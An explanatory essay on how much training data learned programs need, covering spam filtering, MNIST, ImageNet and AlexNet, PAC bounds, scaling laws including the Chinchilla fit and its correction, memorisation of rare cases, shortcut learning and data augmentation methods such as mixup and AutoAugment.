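# How much data learned programs need, and how far research has reduced it

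## What is a learned program, and what part does data play in it?

A learned program is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Learned programs now transcribe speech, translate, label photographs and write prose and computer code. Training them has usually taken a great deal of data, from tens of thousands of examples for a program that reads handwritten digits to trillions of words for the largest language models. Many researchers call data the main bottleneck for these programs, and reducing the amount they need has become a large research field.

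Spam filtering is a good first example because the programmer Paul Graham tried both hand-written rules and a learned program on the same mailbox. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he described spending about six months on the rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his ordinary mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, the filter threw out more legitimate messages, which for most people is far worse than letting some spam in.

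He then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones and had a program count how often each word turned up in each pile. From the counts the program works out, for every reasonably common word, the probability *p* that a message containing it is spam. When new mail arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

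A message counts as spam if it scores above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "promotion" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "shortest" about 0.047, so a message scored on those two words alone would get 0.83 and reach the inbox.

The learned filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no ordinary mail. Graham tested it on his own mail and gave no matching score for his finished rules, so this is not a controlled comparison. The counts turned up clues that few people would think to write a rule about. One of the best was "ff0000", the web code for bright red. Graham still set parts of the filter by hand. He decided what counts as a word, chose the number fifteen, and doubled the counts from ordinary mail to avoid flagging innocent messages.

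### How training works

Graham's filter learned by counting, but most learned programs today are neural networks, which learn by repeated small corrections. A neural network is in effect a very long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce other numbers. The adjustable numbers inside the formula are called its parameters, or weights.

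Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* works through a small network that reads handwritten digits. Rules written by a programmer do badly at this task. A programmer might start with the rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but would soon find too many exceptions to handle.

Training starts instead from examples, each paired with a label, the correct answer. The standard set for digits is MNIST, with 60,000 labelled training images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network takes in an image's 784 brightness values and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest number. With a middle layer of 15 units, as in Nielsen's illustration, such a network has about 12,000 parameters. These start at random values, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

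The training program then computes the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are. Nielsen uses

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a(x)\rVert^2$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *a(x)* is the network's output for image *x*, and *y(x)* is the output it should have given: a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 everywhere else. Counting mistakes would seem more natural. But a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the number of mistakes exactly where it was, so the count gives no hint about which way to go. The loss does shift slightly. Calculus gives the direction in which each parameter should move to lower it, and the training program moves them all a small step that way, then repeats the whole business with more examples, thousands of times over. One complete pass through the training examples is an epoch. Training often runs for many.

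The network would be of little use if it did well only on the images it was trained on, so MNIST has another 10,000 images for testing, from a different group of 250 writers. Nielsen's 74-line program reads digits with over 96 percent accuracy, and refinements later in the book raise that above 99 percent.

The separate test also exposes overfitting. A network with enough parameters can fit the smudges and other accidental details of its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. To catch this early, developers keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on them as training proceeds. If this validation loss starts to rise while the loss on the training examples is still falling, the network is overfitting. The simplest remedy is to collect more examples, because only the real pattern stays the same across them.

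### ImageNet and AlexNet

Digits are an easy case. To recognize everyday objects in photographs, most computer vision researchers around 2010 still relied on features designed by hand. An expert chose which features of an image to measure, and training was used only for the last step, in which a fairly simple classifier learned to sort the measurements. Researchers changed their minds because of a very large labelled dataset and a neural network that could make use of it.

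The dataset was ImageNet. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of the 80,000 noun meanings in WordNet, a database of English words. They searched for each noun and its synonyms on several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the images with a definition and mark those that fitted. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. Confirming a Burmese cat, for example, might take five agreeing votes, far more than confirming a cat. About 49,000 workers labelled images between July 2008 and April 2010. An independent group checked 80 of the categories and found that 99.7 percent of the images were correct.

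Starting in 2010, an annual contest used part of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 contest had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. The leading earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. The first winner, in 2010, had an error of 28.2 percent.

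*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for about 90 epochs, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. Overfitting was a constant problem because the labels held too little information to determine that many parameters. With 1,000 categories, each label supplies only about 10 bits, or about 12 million bits for the whole training set.

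The winning entry also used pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is an initial, broad round of training on plentiful general data, and fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller set of examples for one purpose. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2 percent. Another, pretrained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet and fine-tuned on the contest's images, had an error of 16.6 percent, but it also had an extra layer, so the additional data may not account for all of the improvement. Averaging the outputs of five networks without pretraining gave 16.4 percent, and adding two pretrained networks to the average gave the winning 15.3 percent.

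AlexNet won because of its method and the computing power to run it. The runner-up had the same 1.2 million labelled images and finished about ten points behind, even when AlexNet's pretrained networks are left out. The data still made the result possible, and people often credit it for the win. Krizhevsky and colleagues did so themselves in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint, calling the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In later contests, errors kept falling although the training set stayed the same. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 in 2015 and 2.25 in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong.

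### "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and ran computer vision at Tesla, generalised from cases like this in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, a person writes source code and a compiler turns it into a file the computer can run. In Software 2.0, the source code consists of a dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and an architecture, which is the outline of the network with its parameters still blank. Training, like a compiler, turns this source code into the program, which consists of the finished parameters. Nobody writes these by hand, since there may be millions.

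When a network fails on some rare kind of case, the developers add more labelled examples of that case and train it again, rather than writing code for it. Karpathy expected programming teams to split, with some people growing and cleaning the datasets while a few others maintained the surrounding code. Graham had seen this kind of repair on a small scale with his spam filter. When spammers started misspelling their favourite words, the filter could learn from the new spam without a new rule.

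Karpathy's condition for switching to a learned program is that it should be "significantly easier to collect the data" than to write the program, and he thought a large portion of real-world problems met it. A digit reader meets it, but a payroll system does not, because its rules are already written down. Where examples are rare, expensive or private, the case for training a program is much weaker.

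The compiler analogy is inexact because source code determines what a program will do in every case, including cases the programmer never thought about, while a dataset determines the right behaviour only for the examples in it. Something else has to determine what the program does in other cases. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so their network needed prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. Its architecture assumes, among other things, that nearby pixels in an image are related. Researchers call such built-in assumptions a prior. Karpathy conceded a related weakness, which is that networks can "silently fail" by absorbing biases from their training data, and these biases are very hard to find among millions of examples.

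### What it means to be short of data

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one method reads 96 percent of digits correctly after training on 10,000 images, and a baseline method needs 60,000 to do as well, the first has a data-efficiency factor of 6 over the baseline. The factor might be quite different at 99 percent. It also depends on which data are counted. The fine-tuned networks in the AlexNet entry learned the contest's task from 1.2 million images, or from about 15 million if pretraining is included. Counting pretraining data for one method but not for the other overstates the efficiency of the second.

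The data may be labelled examples, raw material or trials, and these run short for different reasons. Each labelled example, such as an image in ImageNet, takes human effort to produce. Raw text and images need no labels. A language model, for instance, can train by predicting the next token (the unit of text it reads, on average somewhat shorter than a word), because the correct answer is already in the text. Raw text is cheap to collect, but people have written a limited amount of it. A program that learns by acting uses trials in an environment. It plays a game of Go, for example, or moves a robot's arm towards a cup, and gets a score for the result. Trials take time, and outside a simulator they also wear out equipment.

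Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles. A developer short of quality needs data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as experts' worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, or the existing data with the poor material removed. A shortage of coverage means that some knowledge or skills are missing from the data altogether. For example, a developer might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds them.

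ImageNet had all of these problems. In 2009 about a fifth of its categories contained very few images, partly because the web had hardly any pictures of some subjects, such as the vespertilian bat. Later researchers estimated that more than 6 percent of the contest's validation images had wrong labels, well above what early checks had suggested. A million more photographs of the contest's 1,000 categories would not have taught a network the name of anything outside them. In the abstract of a talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, Karpathy described the developer's new job as curating "large, varied, and clean datasets", which would address much the same problems.

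Calling data the main bottleneck, then, means claiming that developers are shorter of suitable data than of any other input, and that more data would improve learned programs the most. Forethought presents the case for this view before disputing much of it. The case is that present training methods need a great deal of data, and that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce what developers gain from larger pretraining runs. On this view, automating the whole economy with these methods might take millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

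Computing power is another candidate for the main bottleneck. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that AlexNet's size was limited mainly by the memory of their graphics processors and by how long they were willing to spend training it. They expected faster processors and bigger datasets to improve the results. Forethought treats computing power as a separate bottleneck because some advances in method may help only in larger training runs.

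The other rival is a way of checking results. Besides its condition about collecting data, *Software 2.0* includes a second, that the approach will spread where "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap". Go is the clearest case. The rules determine who won, so a program can play as many games against itself as its computers allow and learn from every one. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of Karpathy's later thinking about prompts as programs, Dubach reports that tasks with reliably checkable results improve fastest because the check gives training a clearer signal. On this view, the developers of a program for legal advice could own every case file in the country and still be unable to improve it without a quick and reliable way to tell good advice from bad.

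## Why do learned programs need so many examples?

Learning theorists often treat training as a search. The learner starts with a large set of candidate programs, each labelled example rules out the candidates that get it wrong, and the learner returns one of those that remain. For a neural network, every possible setting of the parameters is a candidate. The number of examples needed depends on how many candidates there are and how quickly the examples rule out the bad ones.

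### A bound on the number of examples

Call the set of candidates *H* and the number of them |*H*|. Suppose that one candidate is right in every case, and that the learner returns any candidate that gets all *m* training examples right. Then it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the share of new cases that the developer will let the program get wrong, and δ is the chance of failing to reach that standard because the sample was unlucky. The examples and the new cases must come at random from the same source.

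The proof bounds the chance that a bad candidate, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases, gets all *m* random examples right. A given bad candidate gets one example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them gets every example right is below |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

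For 1 percent error and 99 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01. If the candidates are all programs 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of code), there are 2^1000 of them, so ln|*H*| is about 693, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and *m* is about 70,000 examples. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 16 million bits, so ln|*H*| is about 11 million and *m* is about 1.1 billion.

Almost all of these examples are needed because there are so many candidates. Raising the confidence from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent adds only about 920 examples, but each extra bit of program adds about 69. Each bit takes this many, even though a yes-or-no label can carry a full bit, because some candidates are nearly right. A candidate that is wrong half the time soon fails, but one that is wrong on 2 cases in 100 gets most examples right, and those examples do nothing to rule it out.

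### Why the bound misleads for neural networks

People train neural networks on far fewer than a billion examples per million parameters. If networks needed that many, most would be impossible to train. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network had 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, or about 33 parameters per image. It learned to label every training image correctly, which usually suggests overfitting, but it also labeled 86 percent of the test images correctly. At 16 bits per parameter, the bound gives about 130 million images for that test accuracy, more than 2,500 times as many as the network was trained on.

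The formula correctly gives a number of examples that is always enough, even if the learner picks the worst of the surviving candidates. Neural network training does not select a candidate in this way.

Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing every training label with a random one and training the same network again with the same settings. It fitted all 50,000 random labels but scored only 9.78 percent on the test images, where guessing gives 10 percent. A larger network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet. So these networks can memorise their training sets, and some parameter settings that fit the training examples are useless on new ones. The network had the same number of parameters with true and random labels, so parameter count cannot explain why it generalised only with the true labels. The difference must lie in the prior, meaning how well the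 true labels suit the solutions that training tends to find.

A refined version of the bound makes room for a prior. Before seeing any data, give each candidate *h* a probability *P*(*h*), with the probabilities adding up to 1. For a surviving candidate *h*, the number of examples needed becomes

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If all candidates are equally probable, this reduces to the original formula. But far fewer examples can be enough if the prior favours the kind of program that turns out to work, however many other candidates there are. Guaranteeing Inception's result from 50,000 images would require a prior that gives the trained network a probability of about 1 in 2^10,000. This is equivalent to treating the network as a program of about 10,000 bits, although its parameters take up 26 million bits.

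Researchers still disagree about what this prior consists of. A popular answer is that training tends to find simple solutions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this answer draws its credibility from classical theorems about something different. Those theorems show that a small or simple *set* of candidates leads to good generalisation. The newer accounts use "simplicity" for some property of the single network that training returns, such as having small parameters, and offer no theorem connecting that property to success on new cases. I find this objection hard to answer. The refined bound does not answer it, because it holds for good and bad priors alike and so cannot show that a network's prior suits photographs.

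### No free lunch

A program cannot generalize from examples without a prior, meaning some preference among the possible rules before it sees any data. Suppose a program has to answer yes or no about objects that have three yes-or-no properties. There are eight kinds of object and 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Labels for five of the kinds rule out 248 of the rules. The remaining eight cover every combination of answers for the three unlabeled kinds, so for each of those kinds, four rules give yes and four give no. The examples have eliminated 97 percent of the rules but provided no information about the unlabeled kinds.

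If the learner assumes that the answer depends on at most one property, only eight rules are possible. Three well-chosen examples (the objects that have exactly one property each) are enough to tell these rules apart, and the learner can then work out the answer for all eight objects. But if the answer depends on two properties together, this learner will get some objects wrong however many examples it has.

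The "no free lunch" theorems generalise the point by showing that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than guessing on cases outside its training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues take the lesson to be that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, another name for a prior. A learner can therefore need little data only on problems that its prior suits.

### Error falls as a power of the amount of data

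Theory gives a poor estimate of how much data a network needs, so researchers measure it. They train on larger and larger portions of a dataset and plot the error against the number of examples, producing a learning curve. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. At each step, they roughly doubled the data and searched for the best network size.

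In all four fields, the error followed a power law, error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*), where *m* is the number of examples and *a* and *b* are constants. The larger *b* is, the faster the error falls as examples are added. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many examples.

| Task | Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | about 10 times |
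| Translating German to English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

In the bound above, error falls in proportion to 1/*m*, so doubling the data halves the error. Other theoretical work had predicted an exponent of 0.5, which means that halving the error would take four times the data. In real networks, error falls far more slowly than either predicts. This is a large part of why they need so many examples. Early improvements take relatively few, but each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying the whole dataset again.

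The power law does not cover the entire curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, wrong labels and truly unpredictable cases must keep the error from falling further, although none of the real tasks had reached that point. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, treats the power law as no more than a good candidate, because most of the studies behind it fit the curve by eye or without comparing it with other formulas.

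Hestness and colleagues also found that better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. For networks that predicted text one character at a time, changing the training algorithm cut the error by about 5 percent at every size of dataset. Because the curve is so shallow, achieving the same cut by adding data would take about 1.7 times as much data. A method can therefore have a respectable data-efficiency factor even though each further improvement still requires the same large proportional increase in data.

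### The Chinchilla formula

The figure of 39,000 for predicting words has a flaw, which is that nobody can halve the loss of a language model indefinitely. Text is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect reader. The best-known scaling law for language models therefore has a separate term for this floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

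$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, which here is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would vanish for an infinitely large model. *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

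The researchers used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, the sum of 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 (each rounded). Halving the data term requires multiplying *D* by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. So Chinchilla would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to lower its loss by 0.08, and about 12 times that many to lower it by another 0.04.

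These constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the charts in Hoffmann's paper, and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors of their fit instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the formula less accurate still, because a small change in an exponent has a large effect when *D* is in the billions. One warning sign was the published margins of error, which were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

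| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Data needed to halve that term | about 12 times | about 6.7 times |

On the corrected fit, Chinchilla's shortage of data added about half as much to its loss as the original constants implied, and halving that added loss would take about 9 trillion tokens. The paper's advice to increase parameters and data in equal proportion still holds under the corrected fit, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla actually used. The original constants had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up under changes to the method and data.

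I would not rely on any of the constants far outside the range of the original experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the usual procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits, depending on the set. The formula also assumes a steady supply of new text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it fits poorly when models train on the same text repeatedly.

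### Why the curve is so shallow

Hestness and colleagues could not explain their exponents. For language, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) now give an explanation with no adjustable constants in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. A model predicts the next token better if it can use tokens further back. But the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−*p*), and an estimate of that link from *D* tokens of text has a random error of about 1/√*D*. The model can therefore learn only links larger than this error, which are those up to a distance of about *D*^(1/(2*p*)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as *n*^(−*q*) when *n* earlier tokens are available, the loss approaches its floor as *D*^(−*q*/(2*p*)).

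The team measured *p* and *q* in a collection of children's stories and in Wikipedia articles. The resulting exponents closely matched the learning curves of models they trained on the same texts. According to this explanation, more data helps mainly by letting the model use longer stretches of context. Detecting long-range links takes a great deal of text because they are faint.

This explanation may not hold throughout training. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) accepts that the statistics of language predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, and that this matches the early part of training. According to the paper, the loss later falls with the one-third power of training time, whatever the data, because of how networks turn their outputs into probabilities.

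Another explanation is that much of what a model has to learn appears only rarely in its data. Suppose it must learn a very large number of separate skills or facts whose frequencies follow a power law, so that a few are common and a great many are rare. The model learns the common ones first and then progressively rarer ones, and its loss also falls as a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes this argument but doubts that it is a complete explanation, because the loss also follows a power law when networks learn from random walks on graphs, where the data have no power-law frequencies built in.

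### Rare cases and memorisation

Rare cases take a lot of data to learn, whether or not they explain the exact shape of the curve. A category such as "bird" contains many species, seen from many angles and in different surroundings. A few of these combinations are common, and many are rare. If nothing else in the data resembles a rare combination, a program needs at least one example of it.

Suppose a learner faces 50,000 kinds of case that follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. After 500 random examples, about 57 percent of new cases will belong to a kind that the learner has never seen. That share falls to about 37 percent after 5,000 examples and about 17 percent after 50,000, so each of these tenfold increases in data lowers it by about 20 percentage points.

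Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this distribution to argue that a good learner has to memorise part of its data. By his definition, a learner memorises a label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if that one example were left out. The best policy is to memorise every kind that turns up only once in the training set, even though this looks like overfitting, which the traditional advice is to prevent. Such a kind may never occur again, in which case memorising it does no good. But it may also be one of the many kinds with a frequency of about 1 in 50,000, which together make up a sizeable share of future cases, and the learner cannot tell which it is from a single example.

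In Feldman's example, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. The lowest possible error is about 15 percent, and a learner that does not fit these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. As evidence, he cites privacy research on training methods that prevent a network from memorising any individual label. With these methods, accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST, but from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a set of house numbers in street photographs. The methods also add random noise to training, so preventing memorisation may not account for the whole loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports later experiments on images and text that support Feldman, but notes that the settings used in theoretical proofs may not resemble typical datasets.

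Language models also depend on repetition to learn facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in a test, such as the capital of Uganda, they counted the sentences in the training text that named both the country and the city. They checked whether each model rated the true statement as more likely than versions with other answers. The models were right 26 to 33 percent of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 percent of the time for more frequent facts.

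The team also fitted a curve for the chance that a model recalls a fact after *x* mentions:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{a}}$$

The constant *a* was 0.084 for the weakest model and 0.120 for the best. On these curves, the weakest model needs about 840 mentions of a fact to have a 50% chance of recalling it, while the best needs about 110, though both trained on the same text. Larger models did better mainly on the rarer facts.

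These counts are rough, because a sentence can name a country and a city without stating that one is the capital of the other. All eight models also had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over to current models, which are far larger. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same general pattern when it followed OLMo, an openly documented language model, through its training. In every language tested, how often a fact appeared in the training data strongly predicted whether the model recalled it.

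### When several rules fit the same examples

A learner can also have plenty of examples and still learn the wrong rule, because more than one rule fits them. If an easier rule works on the training data, the learner may learn that one instead. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1 percent of the others. Networks could identify an image's source almost perfectly, and the source was a good clue to the diagnosis. On new images from the same two places, the network ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it 93 percent of the time. On images from Indiana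 University, where this clue was no help, it did so about 82 percent of the time.

The bound does not apply here, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. More X-rays of the same kind would not have helped much either. Only examples for which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers can distinguish the two, and these may be rare. If they make up 1 in 1,000 of the data, a developer needs about 4,600 random examples to have a 99 percent chance of collecting at least one.

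A written rule avoids the problem, as leap years show. A learner given the correct label for every year from 1901 to 2099 would find that "divisible by four" fits all 199. The actual rule excludes years that end a century, such as 1900 and 2100, unless they are divisible by 400. The simpler rule is wrong in only 3 years out of every 400, so it would meet the standard of 1 percent error in the worked example above. A programmer can write the full rule in one line, without any examples, and it will be right for every year. The line can be that short because somebody has already worked out the rule and the programming language already includes division.

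## How much data can altered copies of the same examples replace?

Programmers can't write down the full rule for recognising a cat, but they know parts of it. For example, a cat is still a cat if it stands a little further to the left, faces the other way or sits in yellower light. Data augmentation puts such knowledge into the training set. The training program shifts, crops, mirrors or recolours a labelled photograph, or adds a little random noise, and trains on the result with the label unchanged. It usually makes a new random alteration each time it uses a photograph, so over 100 epochs the network trains on about 100 versions of each one with no extra labelling.

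Which alterations are safe depends on the task. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so rotating digits freely would give some copies the wrong label. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side of the body, which is a rare condition in real patients.

In the earlier example of eight kinds of object and 256 possible rules, suppose the programmer knows that the third property never affects the answer. The training program can then copy each labelled object, switching that property and keeping the label. Each label now covers two kinds of object, so four well-chosen labels are enough instead of eight, and only 16 rules remain possible. The saving comes from the programmer's knowledge, which acts as a prior. If the programmer is wrong and the third property does matter, half or more of the copies may have wrong labels.

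Altered copies provide no information about cases missing from the originals. For example, cropping a photo of a cat does not produce a photo of a bat. Augmentation therefore does little to help with the many rare kinds of case in Feldman's argument.

### Distorted digits, cropped photographs and mixtures

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, altered images of handwritten digits to imitate the small wobbles of a writer's hand. Their program gave every pixel of a digit a random displacement, smoothed these displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and multiplied them by a strength setting. Moderate smoothing bent the digit as if it were made of rubber, while too little broke it up into noise and too much only shifted it to one side.

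On the MNIST digits, a plain two-layer network had an error of 1.6 percent when trained without distortions. Shifts, rotations and skews lowered that to 1.1 percent, and the rubbery distortions lowered it to 0.7 percent. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and so builds in some knowledge of how images are laid out, had an error of 0.6 percent with the simpler distortions and 0.4 percent with the rubbery ones. The plain network therefore made more errors than the convolutional one even with an endless supply of distorted digits.

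AlexNet used cruder alterations on photographs. From each image of 256 by 256 pixels, the training program cut a random square of 224 by 224 and mirrored it half the time. That allows 32 × 32 × 2, or 2,048, versions of each photograph, and about 2.5 billion for the whole training set. The versions overlap so heavily that they are far less useful than 2.5 billion separate photographs would be, but without them Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use a much smaller network to limit overfitting. They also varied the colour and brightness of each photograph, as a change of lighting would, which cut the share of wrong first guesses by more than one percentage point.

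All of these methods rely on somebody knowing which changes are harmless. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed a method that makes do without this. It blends two random training examples, labels included:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, and λ a random number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.7, combining a cat photo with a dog photo gives a blended image labelled "70 percent cat, 30 percent dog". Training on these blends builds in the assumption that a network's answer should change linearly between one example and another.

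On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the error of one network from 5.6 to 4.2 percent. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of ResNet-50, a common network, by only 0.2 percentage points after 90 epochs but by 1.5 after 200, so most of the gain required longer training. Mixup also makes memorising harder. When researchers replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, ordinary training ended with a test error of 44.6 percent, and strong mixup with 12.7 percent.

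The straight-line assumption is often false, and then mixup gives a slightly wrong answer however much data there is. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a small case. The input is either −1 or 1, and the right answer is "yes" a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. The model gives the probability of "yes" as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}$$

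Ordinary training finds *b* = 0 and *w* = ln 3, which matches both shares exactly. Mixup adds points between −1 and 1, and their average labels lie on a straight line from one quarter to three quarters. The model's predictions can only follow an S-shaped curve. To fit the added points better, training reduces *w*, which pulls the predictions at −1 and 1 towards one half.

### Letting a program choose the alterations

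*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a program to search for alterations instead of choosing them by hand. The program could use 16 operations, such as rotating, shearing and inverting colours, each with ten possible strengths and eleven possible probabilities of use. A policy consisted of five pairs of operations, which allows about 2.9 × 10^32 policies. One network proposed a policy, a small image network trained with it, and the image network's accuracy on held-out images served as feedback for the first network. The search tried about 15,000 policies for each dataset and took 5,000 hours of graphics-processor time for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

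The search often chose to invert colours for the house numbers in SVHN, but almost never for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. This makes sense in hindsight, because a 4 is still a 4 when its colours are inverted.

These are the test errors, in percent, of one network, a Wide-ResNet. Cutout is an older alteration that blanks out a square of the image.

| Training images | Standard processing | With Cutout | With AutoAugment |
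|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| SVHN, about 600,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 13.2 | 32.5 | 8.2 |

In percentage points, both the gains from AutoAugment and the losses from a badly chosen alteration are much larger on the small datasets. Cutout, for example, slightly reduced the error on the full set of house numbers but more than doubled it with 1,000 of them. A developer with little data therefore has the most to gain from augmentation, but also the fewest spare labelled examples for checking that an alteration is safe.

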